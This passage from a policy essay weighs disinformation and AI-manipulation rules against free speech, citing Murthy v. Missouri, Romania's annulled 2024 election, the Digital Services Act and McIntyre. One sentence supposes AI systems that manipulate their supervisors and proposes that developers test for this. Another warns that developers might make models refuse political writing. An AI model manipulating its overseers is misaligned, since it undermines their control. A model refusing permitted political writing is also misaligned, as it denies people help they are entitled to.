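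This was a company's decision, but a government can influence such decisions without passing a law. Two states and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had limited the administration's contacts with platforms, because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to seek such a limit. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, and such informal pressure remains hard to challenge.

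Treating disinformation as a catastrophic risk could further widen governments' power to restrict speech. To restrict speech, a government normally has to identify a fairly specific harm. If the possible harm is human extinction, almost any probability seems large enough. If officials believed that a post had a one in a billion chance of contributing to the death of all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be eight deaths, which they could use to justify removing it. Nobody could show that the true chance was one in a trillion. The same reasoning would apply to millions of other posts, including correct ones that officials had misjudged.

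People who warn about AI would also be exposed. A claim that AI may overthrow governments within three years is alarming and impossible to verify today. A minister who wanted to protect the national AI industry could call it disinformation that endangers the economy, while another could apply the word to anyone who denied the danger. Officials would have the strongest motive and the best excuse to silence doubters during a contested shutdown, when the public would most need to ask whether the official account was true.

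Remedies can also do more harm than the influence campaign they respond to. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated effort on TikTok to promote the winner, Călin Georgescu. Supporters of the decision argued that a covertly manipulated vote is not free. But researchers struggle to detect a one-point shift even in a controlled experiment, and the court cancelled more than nine million votes without a reliable way to measure how many the campaign had changed.

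Vague duties can restrict speech without any such dramatic decision. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the law's risk categories as broad and ambiguous, though it finds wide agreement that disinformation is one of the main risks. A platform that can be fined heavily for doing too little, but not for removing lawful posts, has an incentive to remove too much. Developers could respond to the Code's equally broad phrase "distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by making their models refuse to write political arguments. This would have little effect on a governing party with paid speechwriters, but a village campaign against a quarry might lose the only writing help it could afford.

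### Regulating conduct instead of content

The main reply is to write rules about what people do, regardless of what they say. Such a rule could ban running 500 accounts in the names of invented citizens, or hiding that a foreign government is paying for a campaign. One can test a draft by reversing the message, for example from criticizing the government to praising it. If the rule would then treat the fake accounts differently, it regulates content.

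In case B, a law could punish anyone who knowingly impersonates a head of government to make officials take military action. Prosecutors would have to prove the impersonation and its purpose, but not that the recording expressed a false opinion. In case C, a law could require developers to test whether their systems manipulate the people who supervise them, which would not restrict any citizen's speech.

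Conduct rules still need limits. Anonymous political writing has a long history, and the Supreme Court protected it in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), after a woman handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A ban on false names would catch dissidents and whistleblowers, so the rule has to prohibit deceptive coordination rather than anonymity. Similarly, a badly drafted law against impersonation would have applied to Kohls's parody of a real politician's voice as well as to a forged order.

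A conduct rule also does not cover some harmful falsehoods. For example, it would not apply to a famous broadcaster who sincerely tells millions of people that a vaccine is poison, without using fake accounts or impersonating anyone. Supporters of free expression accept this limitation and prefer to answer the broadcaster with better information. Their position is easier to defend when there is time to answer, as in an election campaign, than in an emergency that develops within hours.

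Limits on the institutions themselves also provide some protection. A law can require officials to publish every removal request, give the people affected a quick appeal to an independent court, and expire after two years unless legislators renew it. Article 5 of the AI Act limits regulators differently, by requiring them to prove significant harm and leave lawful persuasion alone. These safeguards would not have helped Yashin, because they depend on courts willing to rule against the government.

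Doing nothing has risks for free expression too. A company whose assistant answers political questions for hundreds of millions of people already decides which arguments they hear, and voters cannot remove its directors. Access for independent researchers, as under the Digital Services Act, could expose a hidden slant without giving officials the power to delete opinions. A regulator might still use the findings to press a company to adopt the regulator's preferred slant. If the law made the regulator publish its requests along with the findings, journalists and rival parties could at least see what it had asked companies to do.
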